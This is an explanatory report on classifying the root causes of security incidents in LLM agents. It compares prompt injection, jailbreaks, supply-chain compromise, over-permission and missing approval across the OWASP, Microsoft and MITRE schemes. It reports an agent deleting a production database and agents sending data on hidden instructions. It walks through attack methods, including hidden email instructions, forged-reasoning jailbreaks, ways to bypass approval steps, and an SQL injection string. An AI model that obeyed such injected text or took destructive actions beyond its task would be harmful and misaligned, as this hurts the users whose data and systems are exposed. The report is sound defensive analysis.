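# Root causes of security incidents in LLM agents: how they are classified and what evidence decides

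## How a tool-using agent works and what counts as a root cause

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The tools may send email, run commands, move money or change a database, so a wrong choice by the model can do damage outside the conversation. Security incidents include leaked files, deleted databases and hostile code that the agent ran.

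Root-cause analysis establishes how an incident began and why nothing stopped it. Five labels are common: UI injection, jailbreak, supply-chain compromise, tool over-permission and missing approval. They overlap, and public accounts often give little basis for choosing among them. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, observe that news stories and company posts usually describe the outcome but rarely the mechanism. A deleted database may be the result of a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and each needs a different fix.

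### The agent loop

In an invented incident, the office manager of a property company asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a request in white text on a white background to send the latest signed contract to an outside address. The assistant forwards the contract. The manager receives an accurate summary and does not notice that the contract was sent.

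Two other parties had given the assistant instructions before the manager typed anything. The model's maker had set its general rules, and the operator, the company that built the assistant on top of the model, had written standing instructions and a list of tools. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the operator (which it calls the "developer"), then the user's. Text that a tool returns has no authority unless someone higher in the order delegates it. Under that rule, the stranger's email was only material to summarise, though its authority would have been less clear if the manager had written "do whatever these emails ask".

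The incident then ran as follows.

1. The assistant's software put together the standing instructions, the list of tools and the manager's request, and passed them to the model.
2. The model produced a tool call, a structured request to read the inbox. Ordinary software carried it out, since a model by itself can only produce output.
3. The software added the messages, the stranger's among them, to the conversation and ran the model again.
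4. The model produced a call to search for the contract and, after another round, a call to send it.
5. The mail server checked the assistant's credentials, found them valid and delivered the contract.
6. The model wrote the summary and ended its turn.

OpenAI describes the same cycle of tool call, result and further call, and warns that some effects, such as a sent email, are difficult or impossible to reverse. The fifth step separates an agent from a chatbot. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this difference "authority amplification", meaning that the agent acts with the user's privileges, so a manipulated prompt leads to a wrong action rather than only wrong text.

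### One stream of tokens

Text from every source reaches the model through the same channel, even when the sources are ranked. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, the input format of its gpt-oss models, shows this with a weather example. A single string holds the system message, the operator's instructions with three function definitions, a user's question about San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's output, which reports sunny weather. Special markers open and close each message and name its role. Software converts the whole string, including the markers, into a sequence of numbered tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next.

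The stranger's white text and the manager's request therefore reached the model by the same route, with different markers around them. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows an attacker's text as an instruction. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

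The markers do have some effect, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how much. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using identical web text inside different role markers so that the classifier could learn only what the markers contribute. They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as user text. The classifier still gave the passages that sounded like the model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text, so style outweighed the marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out secret data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier found the least role confusion and 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, but an intervention supports it. When they reworded forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style but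 keep its argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Most crude injections still fail. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a web page contained a fake user command to upload a secrets file. All but one of the models obeyed it in 0 to 2% of runs, while gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%. Adding forged reasoning alongside the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%, which fits their view that models mainly resist attacks they have learned to recognise. The shared stream explains why injection is possible, but it only partly explains an incident, because it was also present in every run that ended harmlessly.

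### Entry point, decision, enabling conditions and impact

In the contract case, the entry point, where the harmful instruction first entered the system, was the stranger's email. The agent's decision was the call that sent the contract. Several enabling conditions let that decision take effect: the assistant had a send function although its task was to summarise, its credentials allowed sending, and nobody had to confirm the send. The impact was that a stranger received a confidential contract.

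Reports often name an incident after its entry point. Andrea Politano (2026) objects to this in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, which approaches the problem as operational risk in financial firms. Politano classifies prompt injection as a cause, the unauthorised action as the event, and the loss as the impact. An event can have many causes, but each incident must have only one event class so that a firm doesn't count the same loss twice.

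In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) classify causes differently, using an approach borrowed from the study of human error in aviation and other hazardous work. System factors are choices of design and training. Contextual factors include the available tools and the content the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision or execution, and they are the causes closest to the harm. Here the stranger's email is a contextual factor and weak screening of incoming text is a system factor, and both belong in the account. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that some factors are hard to classify as either system or contextual, and they advise choosing the category that best points to a correction.

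### The counterfactual test

Accident investigators decide whether a condition was a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* uses this test to define a contributing safety factor as one whose absence at the relevant time would have changed what followed.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, applies the same reasoning to a case much like the invented one. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a risk now ranked third for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026), describes a mailbox assistant that only needs to read mail but uses an add-on that can also send it. A malicious email gets the assistant to forward sensitive information. Any one of three changes would have prevented the leak: an add-on without a send function, read-only credentials, or a user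 who reviews and sends each draft manually. OWASP lists a cap on the sending rate separately because it would only have reduced the damage. Removing the malicious email would also have prevented the leak, so at least four conditions pass the test.

Read-only credentials stop the message whatever the model decides, but a confirmation step stops it only if the manager reads the request and refuses. An investigator who names missing approval as a cause is therefore also predicting that the manager would have done so.

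The model's own variability is a further difficulty. The same agent may forward the contract on Monday and ignore the hidden line on Tuesday, so one harmless rerun proves little. Wang and colleagues therefore state the test as a difference between two probabilities. For a model *M*, a suspected hazard *H* and a harm *h*, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

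where *do* means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. For an injection, they compare runs that contain the hostile text with runs that have neutral text of equal length in the same position. Suppose the assistant leaks the contract in 6 of 20 runs with the stranger's line and in none of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.30.

Now suppose the experimenter keeps the hostile line and removes the permission to send. The leak again happens in 0 of 20 runs, and the estimated effect is again 0.30. The test can separate causes from irrelevant conditions, but when several conditions are each necessary, it gives them all the same score and no reason to call one of them the root cause.

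Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that naming a "root cause" after an accident is fundamentally wrong, because an overt failure takes multiple faults. This objection is sound against anyone who claims to have found the only cause. It has less force when "root cause" means any condition whose removal would have prevented the harm, since several conditions may then qualify.

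Assigning a single root cause to each incident still requires a convention, and the conventions in use differ, so two careful analysts could agree on every fact of the contract leak and still record different root causes. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they would file the leak under "untrusted instruction". OWASP's entry places the root cause in excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, regardless of what made the model malfunction.

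### Five labels for one incident

Much of the overlap among the five labels disappears once each is tied to the question it settles.

| Label | Meaning | Question | Who usually makes the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI injection | Hostile instructions, or a fake control, in the page or screen that the agent reads | Where did the instruction come from? | The model's maker and the operator's engineers who handle incoming content |
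| Jailbreak | Input by which a user gets a model to do what its maker's safety rules forbid | Whose rule did the model break? | The maker's safety team |
| Supply-chain compromise | A hostile or altered component, such as a package, plugin or tool server, that the agent system trusts | Which component did someone alter? | Whoever selects and updates the software |
| Tool over-permission | Tools or credentials that allow more than the task needs | What did the credentials allow? | Administrators of accounts and access |
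| Missing approval | A high-impact action without the confirmation that a human process would have required | Who had to agree? | Product designers and the owner of the business process |

The over-permission label clearly fits the contract leak, since an agent doesn't need to be able to send mail to summarise it. The missing-approval label fits only if the company requires approval, such as a partner's sign-off, before a contract leaves the office. If staff forward contracts freely, no approval was missing, even though a confirmation step might have prevented the leak. UI injection has no standard definition, but the label suits an assistant that reads the inbox as a page in a browser. If software fetches the text of the message directly, specialists would more likely call the attack indirect prompt injection, meaning that the hostile text arrives in content the agent reads rather than being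 typed to the agent.

The jailbreak label does not fit because the manager was not trying to bypass any restriction, and forwarding a contract breaks none of the model maker's general safety rules. Those rules would apply if a different hidden line had led the model to write a bomb threat, and specialists disagree about whether to call that a jailbreak, an injection or both.

No one tampered with a component in this example either. But suppose the stranger's email is harmless, and an update to the mail add-on puts the forwarding instruction in its description of the send function. The model receives that description in the same stream of text as its other input, so the incident is a supply-chain compromise by origin and a prompt injection by mechanism. If the update instead uses ordinary code to copy every attachment to the stranger, the copying happens without any decision by the model,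 and the incident is only a supply-chain compromise.

Such combinations are common enough that *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) does not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. In its example, an injection arrives in a poisoned document, is disguised with unusual characters, exposes the operator's instructions and then triggers a call to a tool with too many privileges.

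### Where each label sends the repair

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend very different defences for different attackers. For an attacker who controls outside content, they recommend provenance labels, isolation of that content and minimal privileges. For an attacker in the supply chain, they recommend signed software and dependency scans, and for a user who types jailbreaks, refusal training and output filters. Few organisations have one team that handles all these defences.

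The label can even determine whether anyone takes up the case. OpenAI (2026) opened a public reward programme for safety flaws that accepts reports of outside text hijacking a user's agent only if the behaviour recurs in at least half of attempts. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions go to a separate security programme, and staff may move reports between the two according to "scope and ownership". Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns. With 6 leaks in 20 runs, the contract case would miss the threshold for a hijacking report, but the operator would still have ample reason to withdraw the send permission.

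A company that records the leak only as an injection may add a filter for hidden text and leave that permission in place. The assistant could then send the next contract to the wrong person through a simple misreading, with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a summary of an OWASP review, makes the same connection with a 2025 case in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database. Nobody had attacked it, but an attacker would have used the same permissions that allowed the deletion. OWASP concludes that organisations should stop keeping AI safety and AI security in separate teams when an agent acts on live data.

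## How prompt injection, jailbreaks and software flaws differ by definition

Specialists agree that a stranger's email that gets an assistant to forward a contract is a prompt injection. They disagree about whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection, and they have not settled how to distinguish either from an ordinary software flaw.

### The narrow definition

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In a March 2024 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (2025), he defined it as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. He defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Willison holds that an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

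A translation app might combine the developer's instruction, "Translate the following into French", with whatever the user types. If the user tells the model to ignore that instruction and recite a pirate poem, it may comply. This is prompt injection because the user's text overrides the developer's instruction, but it isn't a jailbreak because it breaks no safety rule. Someone who persuades a model with no developer prompt to give a napalm recipe has jailbroken it, but this isn't prompt injection because there was no developer instruction to override.

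Attacks on most commercial chatbots are harder to classify because the operator's prompt precedes whatever the user types, so even a jailbreak involves joined text. Joined text is therefore necessary for an injection but not enough to identify one. The investigator still has to establish whether the attacker subverted the operator's instructions, the model's training, or both. Willison concedes that injections and jailbreaks overlap a good deal, because developers write many safety features as instructions in the prompt, where an injection can defeat them.

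The 2024 wording refers to untrusted *user* input, which suits a translation app better than an agent reading a stranger's email. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, later described the problem as mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context, which covers both cases. Companies that build agents sometimes define prompt injection more narrowly. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described it in October 2025 as attackers hiding instructions in websites, emails or other sources. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 likewise described attacks that come from the agent's surroundings, such as pop-ups and hidden text. The pirate poem would not fit either description, because the user typed the order openly.

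The strongest argument for keeping the terms separate is that defences against jailbreaks may not stop prompt injection. Willison compares a jailbreak, in which a user asks for a napalm recipe in the style of a grandmother's bedtime story, with a prompt injection, in which an email contains an instruction for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. A detector trained on jailbreaks may block the napalm request but let the email through. The email mentions nothing forbidden, so a list of dangerous topics won't catch it. The user could properly make almost the same request, and the email is harmful only because a stranger wrote it.

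Willison also argued in 2024 that prompt injection was a far more serious risk than jailbreaking, since most jailbreaks produced only embarrassing screenshots. That argument now looks weaker. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, apparently over a reported jailbreak, according to the company's statement in Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* (2026).

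### The broad definition

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the term more widely, as any manipulation of a model's responses through specific inputs, and calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection". SC Media describes jailbreaking as techniques that get the model to ignore its safety protocols altogether. According to the security company Invicti (2026), OWASP widened the entry again for the 2026 edition to include attacks that cross between media such as text and images, attacks that persist in an agent's memory, and how far the damage an agent does can reach.

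The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also took the broad view. Its early 2024 report on attacks against machine learning classified jailbreaks as a type of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification at the time. Ye and colleagues cite the report's 2025 edition for the division into direct and indirect injection. They equate direct injection with delivery by the user and indirect injection with delivery through a tool.

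The strongest argument for the broad usage is that both attacks may exploit the same failure. Xu and colleagues list indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate threats but give them the same primary mechanism, "instruction boundary collapse", in which the system fails to keep instructions apart from content. The same methods can also be used for both attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections by attacking them repeatedly, adjusting each attempt to the results of the last. Willison reports that the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

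The broad label is also practical because it lets people report an incident as a prompt injection without guessing who wrote the hostile text or why. They may have the text and the bad output long before anyone knows either.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking can share methods and still be different kinds of incident. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct, though it says each technique can enable the other. Sander Schulhoff, who writes about prompting, once thought jailbreaking was simply the kind of injection that violates a company's terms of service, but changed position after an online exchange with Willison and others. Schulhoff's *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) now defines injection more narrowly, tying it to the model's inability to tell the developer's instructions from other text.

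The narrow usage of "prompt injection" is more informative for finding causes because it separates attacks that need different repairs. The AI security company Pillar Security makes a similar point about buying defences, since a product sold as "prompt injection protection" may cover jailbreaks, injections or some mixture. The broad usage does little harm if an investigator also records the facts it leaves out.

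### Attacker, rule and carrier

Those facts are who the attacker was, whose rule the model broke, and which text contained the instruction. The attacker may be the user or a third party. The rule may come from the model's maker, the operator or the user, though a user's rule is usually just the task they set. The instruction may appear in a typed message, a web page, an email or a tool's description. Two easy cases and three invented hard ones show how these facts combine.

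| Case | Attacker | Whose rule | Carrier | Narrow usage | Broad usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets an assistant to forward a contract | Third party | User's | Email | Injection | Injection |
| A user coaxes a napalm recipe from a chatbot | User | Maker's | User's message | Jailbreak | Injection, jailbreak type |
| A web page contains hidden jailbreak wording | Third party | Maker's and user's | Web page | Both | Injection, jailbreak type |
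| A customer overrides a shop's instructions | User | Operator's | User's message | Injection | Injection |
| A tenant pastes in a hostile letter unawares | Third party | User's | User's message | Injection | Injection |

In the web-page case, a user asks a browsing agent to summarise a chemistry forum. A hidden paragraph there contains the grandmother story, and the agent includes a napalm recipe in its summary. The paragraph is worded like a jailbreak, but the user did not attempt one. Recording the incident only as a jailbreak would wrongly direct suspicion at the user, while recording it only as an injection might mean that it never reaches the maker's safety team. Either better isolation of web content or firmer refusal training would have prevented the harm, so both labels point to a useful repair.

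In the shop case, the operator has told its assistant never to offer more than a 10% discount. A customer types that the earlier instructions no longer apply and gets 90% off. No model maker has a safety rule about discounts, though many people would still call this a jailbreak. It is an injection under Willison's definition, but neither an injection nor a jailbreak under the descriptions by Stuckey and Anthropic, since the customer hid nothing in the agent's environment. The obvious fix is for the shop's checkout software to reject any discount above 10%.

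In the last case, a tenant pastes a landlord's letter into an assistant that can send email and asks for a plain English version. Small print in the letter tells the assistant to accept a rent increase, and it does. The attack is indirect if classified by author, because the landlord is the attacker and wrote the instruction, but direct if classified by channel, because the instruction arrived in the tenant's own message, which the software marked entirely as user text. An investigator who looked only at that label would blame the tenant, so assigning blame requires knowing the author. Choosing a fix requires knowing the channel, because a filter on web pages and incoming mail would not have examined the pasted letter.

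People can disagree about what the maker's rule should forbid. In the June 2026 episode, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but complied when researchers asked it to "fix this code". The government reportedly considered this a jailbreak, but Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended. No detail about the attacker or the text would settle their disagreement.

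### What role confusion does to the border

Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh a role marker, so text that imitates a privileged role gains that role's authority. They call this "role confusion".

The experiment in which rewording forged reasoning cut its success rate from 61% to 10% tested chat rather than agents. It added the forgeries to 313 harmful requests that the models otherwise almost always refused. Some of the forgeries were absurd, such as a supposed policy that allows help with making cocaine if the user is wearing a green shirt. The quality of the argument made little difference, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

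Measurements inside the model changed along with the attack's success rate. The role classifier gave the original forgeries an average 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for genuine reasoning. After the rewording, the forgeries scored 29%, and the classifier mostly identified them as user text. Across the 626 attempts with original and reworded forgeries, the attack succeeded 9% of the time where the forged text scored lowest and 90% where it scored highest.

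Classified by attacker, rule and carrier, these attacks are jailbreaks, because a user typed them to break the maker's rules. But they work by impersonation, which also works when a web page carries the forged reasoning to an agent. Ye and colleagues therefore count a chat jailbreak as a prompt injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role, and they note that jailbreaking also includes other attacks. By this definition, the forged policy is a prompt injection, but the grandmother story presumably is not, since the user speaks as a user throughout.

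The mechanism therefore does not cleanly separate jailbreaks from prompt injections, because jailbreaks work through different mechanisms and some share one with injections. An investigator can still determine who attacked and whose rule the model broke without looking inside the model. The carrier still identifies the point of entry, but it is a poor guide to how much authority the model gave the text.

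Better role perception would also solve only part of the problem. A model that always recognised its sources could ignore forged reasoning and strangers' commands but still comply with a persuasive user. The shop's case may lie between role confusion and persuasion. Ye and colleagues found that the later text appears in the prompt, the less strongly the model perceives it as the operator's, and that inserting more operator markers made no difference. This might help a customer's message override a long set of instructions.

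Their evidence is narrower than their claim to have explained prompt injection in general. They measured role perception in four modestly sized models, of between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and tested forged reasoning and fake user commands. They leave open whether other families of injection work the same way.

### Does the exploit depend on the model?

A software flaw is an error in ordinary code or configuration that an attacker can exploit however the model responds. If the mail assistant's preview function runs any script it finds in an attachment, opening the message is enough to start the attack, regardless of the email's wording, and a patch fixes the flaw. The contract leak, by contrast, happens only when the model complies.

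A second sign of a software flaw is that a code change can close it, but this sign can mislead. Removing the assistant's send function from the code reliably stops the leak, but the model is still just as easy to deceive and might give the manager a false summary. The investigator therefore needs to know whether the change removes the fault or only one of its consequences.

Many incidents involve both a prompt injection and a software flaw. If an agent's send function inserts the recipient's address into a system command, a hostile email can cause the model to send a message to an address that is really a command. The injection triggers the tool call, and the flaw in the code lets that call give the attacker control of the machine. Fixing the code would prevent the second step even if the model still followed instructions in hostile emails.

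### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Suppose the property company's website lets staff search for a tenant by name, and its software builds the database command by joining strings:

`SELECT * FROM tenants WHERE name = '` + *input* + `'`

Someone who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name changes the command. The quotation mark after the *x* ends the name early, the rest becomes a condition that is always true, and the database returns every tenant. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately. The database determines the command's structure first, so nothing in the name can alter it.

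Developers create prompt injection and SQL injection vulnerabilities in the same way, by joining trusted instructions to untrusted input. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, calls this the root cause of both attacks. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also relates prompt injection to the older weaknesses behind SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser.

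Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can, because a language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands. Role markers were supposed to provide that separation. But when Ye and colleagues put text written in a user's style inside a tool marker, their classifier still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model.

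The data also differ, because a tenant's name never needs to act as a command, whereas a manager may want an assistant to do what a colleague asks in an email. Whether a sentence in that email is data or an instruction depends on what the manager authorised, so no fixed grammar can separate the two.

Chance is a further difference. The SQL string above works every time until someone repairs the code, whereas a prompt injection may work once in a hundred attempts. That can make a partial defence look adequate. Willison objects that 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%:

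$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

For an investigator, "the system mixed instructions with data" is a weaker finding than "the code built an SQL command from raw input", because it is true of every agent that reads outside content. With the SQL finding, the investigator can identify a line to rewrite. For an agent, the useful repair is to limit the consequences of mixing instructions with data. Willison endorses a rule from a paper on agent design that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

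### How the CWE catalogue treats prompting

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of recurring errors in software and hardware, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Security teams use its numbers to record the weakness behind a vulnerability. *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. MITRE classifies this weakness under command injection, in line with the analogy to SQL injection. It treats "prompt injection" as a name for the attack, which may exploit this weakness or others.

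MITRE's guidance restricts when the number should be used. MITRE advises that the root cause might be a different weakness if the main concern is jailbreaking, or a prompt built from third-party sources that should not have been trusted, as in indirect prompt injection. The contract leak, though a typical attack on an agent, may therefore not belong under the catalogue's main entry for prompting. But in its longer description of the same weakness, MITRE warns about untrusted data from external sources, so a careful analyst could defend either classification.

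MITRE's two worked examples differ in whether they are software flaws. In one, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a demand for a pirate poem to one of the numbers. The fix is to accept only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits, which blocks the demand before it reaches the model. This works because a valid input has a narrow format, unlike an email.

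The other example is a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its instructions. MITRE suggests adding an instruction to refuse requests for the token and considers the risk "significantly mitigated", though it warns that only thorough testing and monitoring could confirm this. Willison calls such additions "prompt begging" and expects them to fail. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions, which is a much stronger defense because the model can't reveal a token it never received.

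People use the number more freely than the guidance suggests. In November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under it. One lets a user extract an operator's hidden prompt, much like the customer who overrides the shop. Amazon also used the number for a fault in its agent tools, which the vulnerability database GCVE lists. The fault let a crafted prompt bypass a human consent step until a software update fixed it.

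In an April 2026 note to its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. It also doubts that the distinction between control and data is as fundamental as AI researchers suppose, because its catalogue classifies insecure behaviour whether it comes from design, code, configuration or training. It adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common in all kinds of software.

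## The classification lists published by security bodies

Besides MITRE's CWE catalogue, security teams that work on agents use two lists from OWASP, a taxonomy from Microsoft, and ATLAS, another MITRE catalogue. These four classify risks, failures or attackers' techniques, so an incident can have a code in each of them while its cause is still undetermined.

### What each scheme classifies

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entries' codes begin with ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, hundreds of people contributed, and the expert reviewers included staff of NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon. The entries respond to attacks and failures that were already known.

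| Code | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts redirect the agent |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses legitimate tools destructively |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent uses |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run hostile code |
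| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own initiative |

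These entries describe different stages of an incident, so a single attack could involve all three. ASI04 covers where the problem entered, ASI05 covers what the agent then did, and ASI08 covers how far the damage spread.

OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a model used as a component of an application. Its project leads told Help Net Security (*OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026) that the risk moves to the agentic list once the model becomes "an actor" with tools and memory. The two lists still overlap, because the LLM list has an entry for excessive agency, which is largely about tools. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, notes that many real incidents fall on the border between the lists and that OWASP advises reading both.

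OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its LLM list 3 August 2026. The list arranges its ten risks in three concentric rings, with entry points on the outside and impacts at the centre (DCOD, *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026*, 2026).

| Ring | Risks, with their 2026 rank |
|---|---|
| Entry points | Prompt injection (1), supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5) |
| Amplifiers | Excessive agency (3), hidden context exposure (8), vector and embedding weaknesses (9), improper output handling (10) |
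| Impacts | Sensitive information disclosure (2), unbounded consumption (6), misinformation (7) |

Three codes apply to the contract leak: prompt injection for the stranger's email, excessive agency for the unneeded send function, and sensitive information disclosure for the loss of the contract. Someone who records only the last code records the result but not how it happened.

Even the rings do not reliably separate cause from effect. Misinformation counts as an impact, but in an example from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it starts the incident. A coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If another agent had acted on the ticket, the false report would have been the entry point for any resulting damage.

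Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack AI systems to find their faults, classifies failure modes, the ways in which an agent system can go wrong. It built the first version, of April 2025, from interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience. Version 2.0, of June 2026, draws on a further year of tests against deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven additions:

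- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plugin, tool server or prompt template contains hostile instructions in plain language.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that the coordinating agent does not check.
- Computer use agent visual attack: something on the screen looks harmless to a person but instructs the agent.
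- Session context contamination: material planted early in a session biases later steps.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for instance by poisoning a tool's description.
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules that trigger a request for approval.

Some of these categories overlap. A mail add-on with a forwarding instruction in its description would fit both supply chain compromise and plugin abuse. Microsoft distinguishes its new mode from traditional supply chain compromise, such as an add-on that copies attachments with ordinary code.

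MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques, the steps attackers take against AI systems. MITRE compiles it from reported attacks and demonstrations by researchers. The Replit deletion does not fit naturally in this catalogue because nobody attacked the agent.

### Where the five labels fit

The table gives the closest entry for each label. In Microsoft's column, cross-domain prompt injection (its name for indirect injection) and human-in-the-loop bypass come from version 1.0, and the other named modes are new.

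| Label | OWASP agentic list | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Microsoft | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI injection | ASI01 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Computer use agent visual attack; cross-domain prompt injection | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection |
| Jailbreak | No separate entry | Part of LLM01 | None of the seven additions | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak |
| Supply-chain compromise | ASI04 | LLM04 Supply Chain | Agentic supply chain compromise; MCP and plugin abuse | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise |
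| Tool over-permission | ASI03, sometimes ASI02 | LLM03 Excessive Agency (functionality, permissions) | None of the seven additions | No technique |
| Missing approval | No separate entry | LLM03 Excessive Agency (autonomy) | Human-in-the-loop bypass, if an approval step existed | No technique |

Neither OWASP list has a separate entry for jailbreaks. Respan explains that the 2026 LLM list still counts them as prompt injections, now specifically as direct ones. ATLAS gives them their own number, which is closer to Willison's narrow usage. A company that counts incidents only by OWASP code can't tell how many involved a user trying to defeat the model's safety rules and how many involved instructions in a stranger's email.

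The lists make it even harder to record that an agent needed no approval. ASI09 covers a person who approved something after being misled, and Microsoft's bypass category applies only if there was an approval step to bypass. Only the LLM list's entry on excessive agency clearly covers an agent that was never required to get approval.

The difference affects the repair. The company needs a better approval request if the property manager clicks "yes" to the fiftieth one of the morning without reading it, but if the assistant sends the contract without asking, the company needs to decide whether to require approval.

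Microsoft's testers exploited the bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. They also exploited systems in which the model itself decides when to ask for approval, since an attacker can influence that decision. Microsoft recommends fixed rules for when approval is necessary, and approval requests that software generates from the actual tool call rather than the agent's description of it.

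These findings come from professional attackers who chose their methods. They are good evidence that many approval steps are weak, but not of how often a weak one leads to actual harm.

### The three parts of excessive agency

OWASP divides excessive agency into functionality, permissions and autonomy, which separates over-permission from missing approval within a single entry.

Excessive functionality means a tool can do more than the task requires. A developer may want an agent to read documents but choose an add-on that can also modify and delete them. A team may try a plugin, switch to another, and leave the first one available to the agent. A tool meant to run one system command may accept any command.

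Excessive permissions are a problem with the account a tool uses. An add-on that only reads data may log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete records. Another may serve one user at a time but connect through a privileged account that can open every user's files. Whoever administers access is responsible for narrowing the account's permissions, whereas removing an unneeded function falls to the tool's maintainer.

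Excessive autonomy means the system carries out a high-impact action without an independent check. OWASP's example is an add-on that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

The 2026 edition keeps all three parts, according to both Respan and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It also recommends that privileged calls go through ordinary software with fixed rules, which checks each call's purpose and details when it runs.

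Two hypothetical agents show why the parts need separate records. The first is assigned to delete expired tenant records and wrongly deletes 4,000 current ones in a single run. It needed the delete function and the matching permission, so the only possible excess is autonomy. The second is assigned only to summarise tenant records but deletes some through a function it didn't need. A confirmation step might have stopped it, but removing the function is simpler. "LLM03" would be the correct code for both agents, but it would not show that they need different repairs.

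OWASP's autonomy is also broader than the missing-approval label, because OWASP's guidance asks for verification of any high-impact action, which software can sometimes provide.

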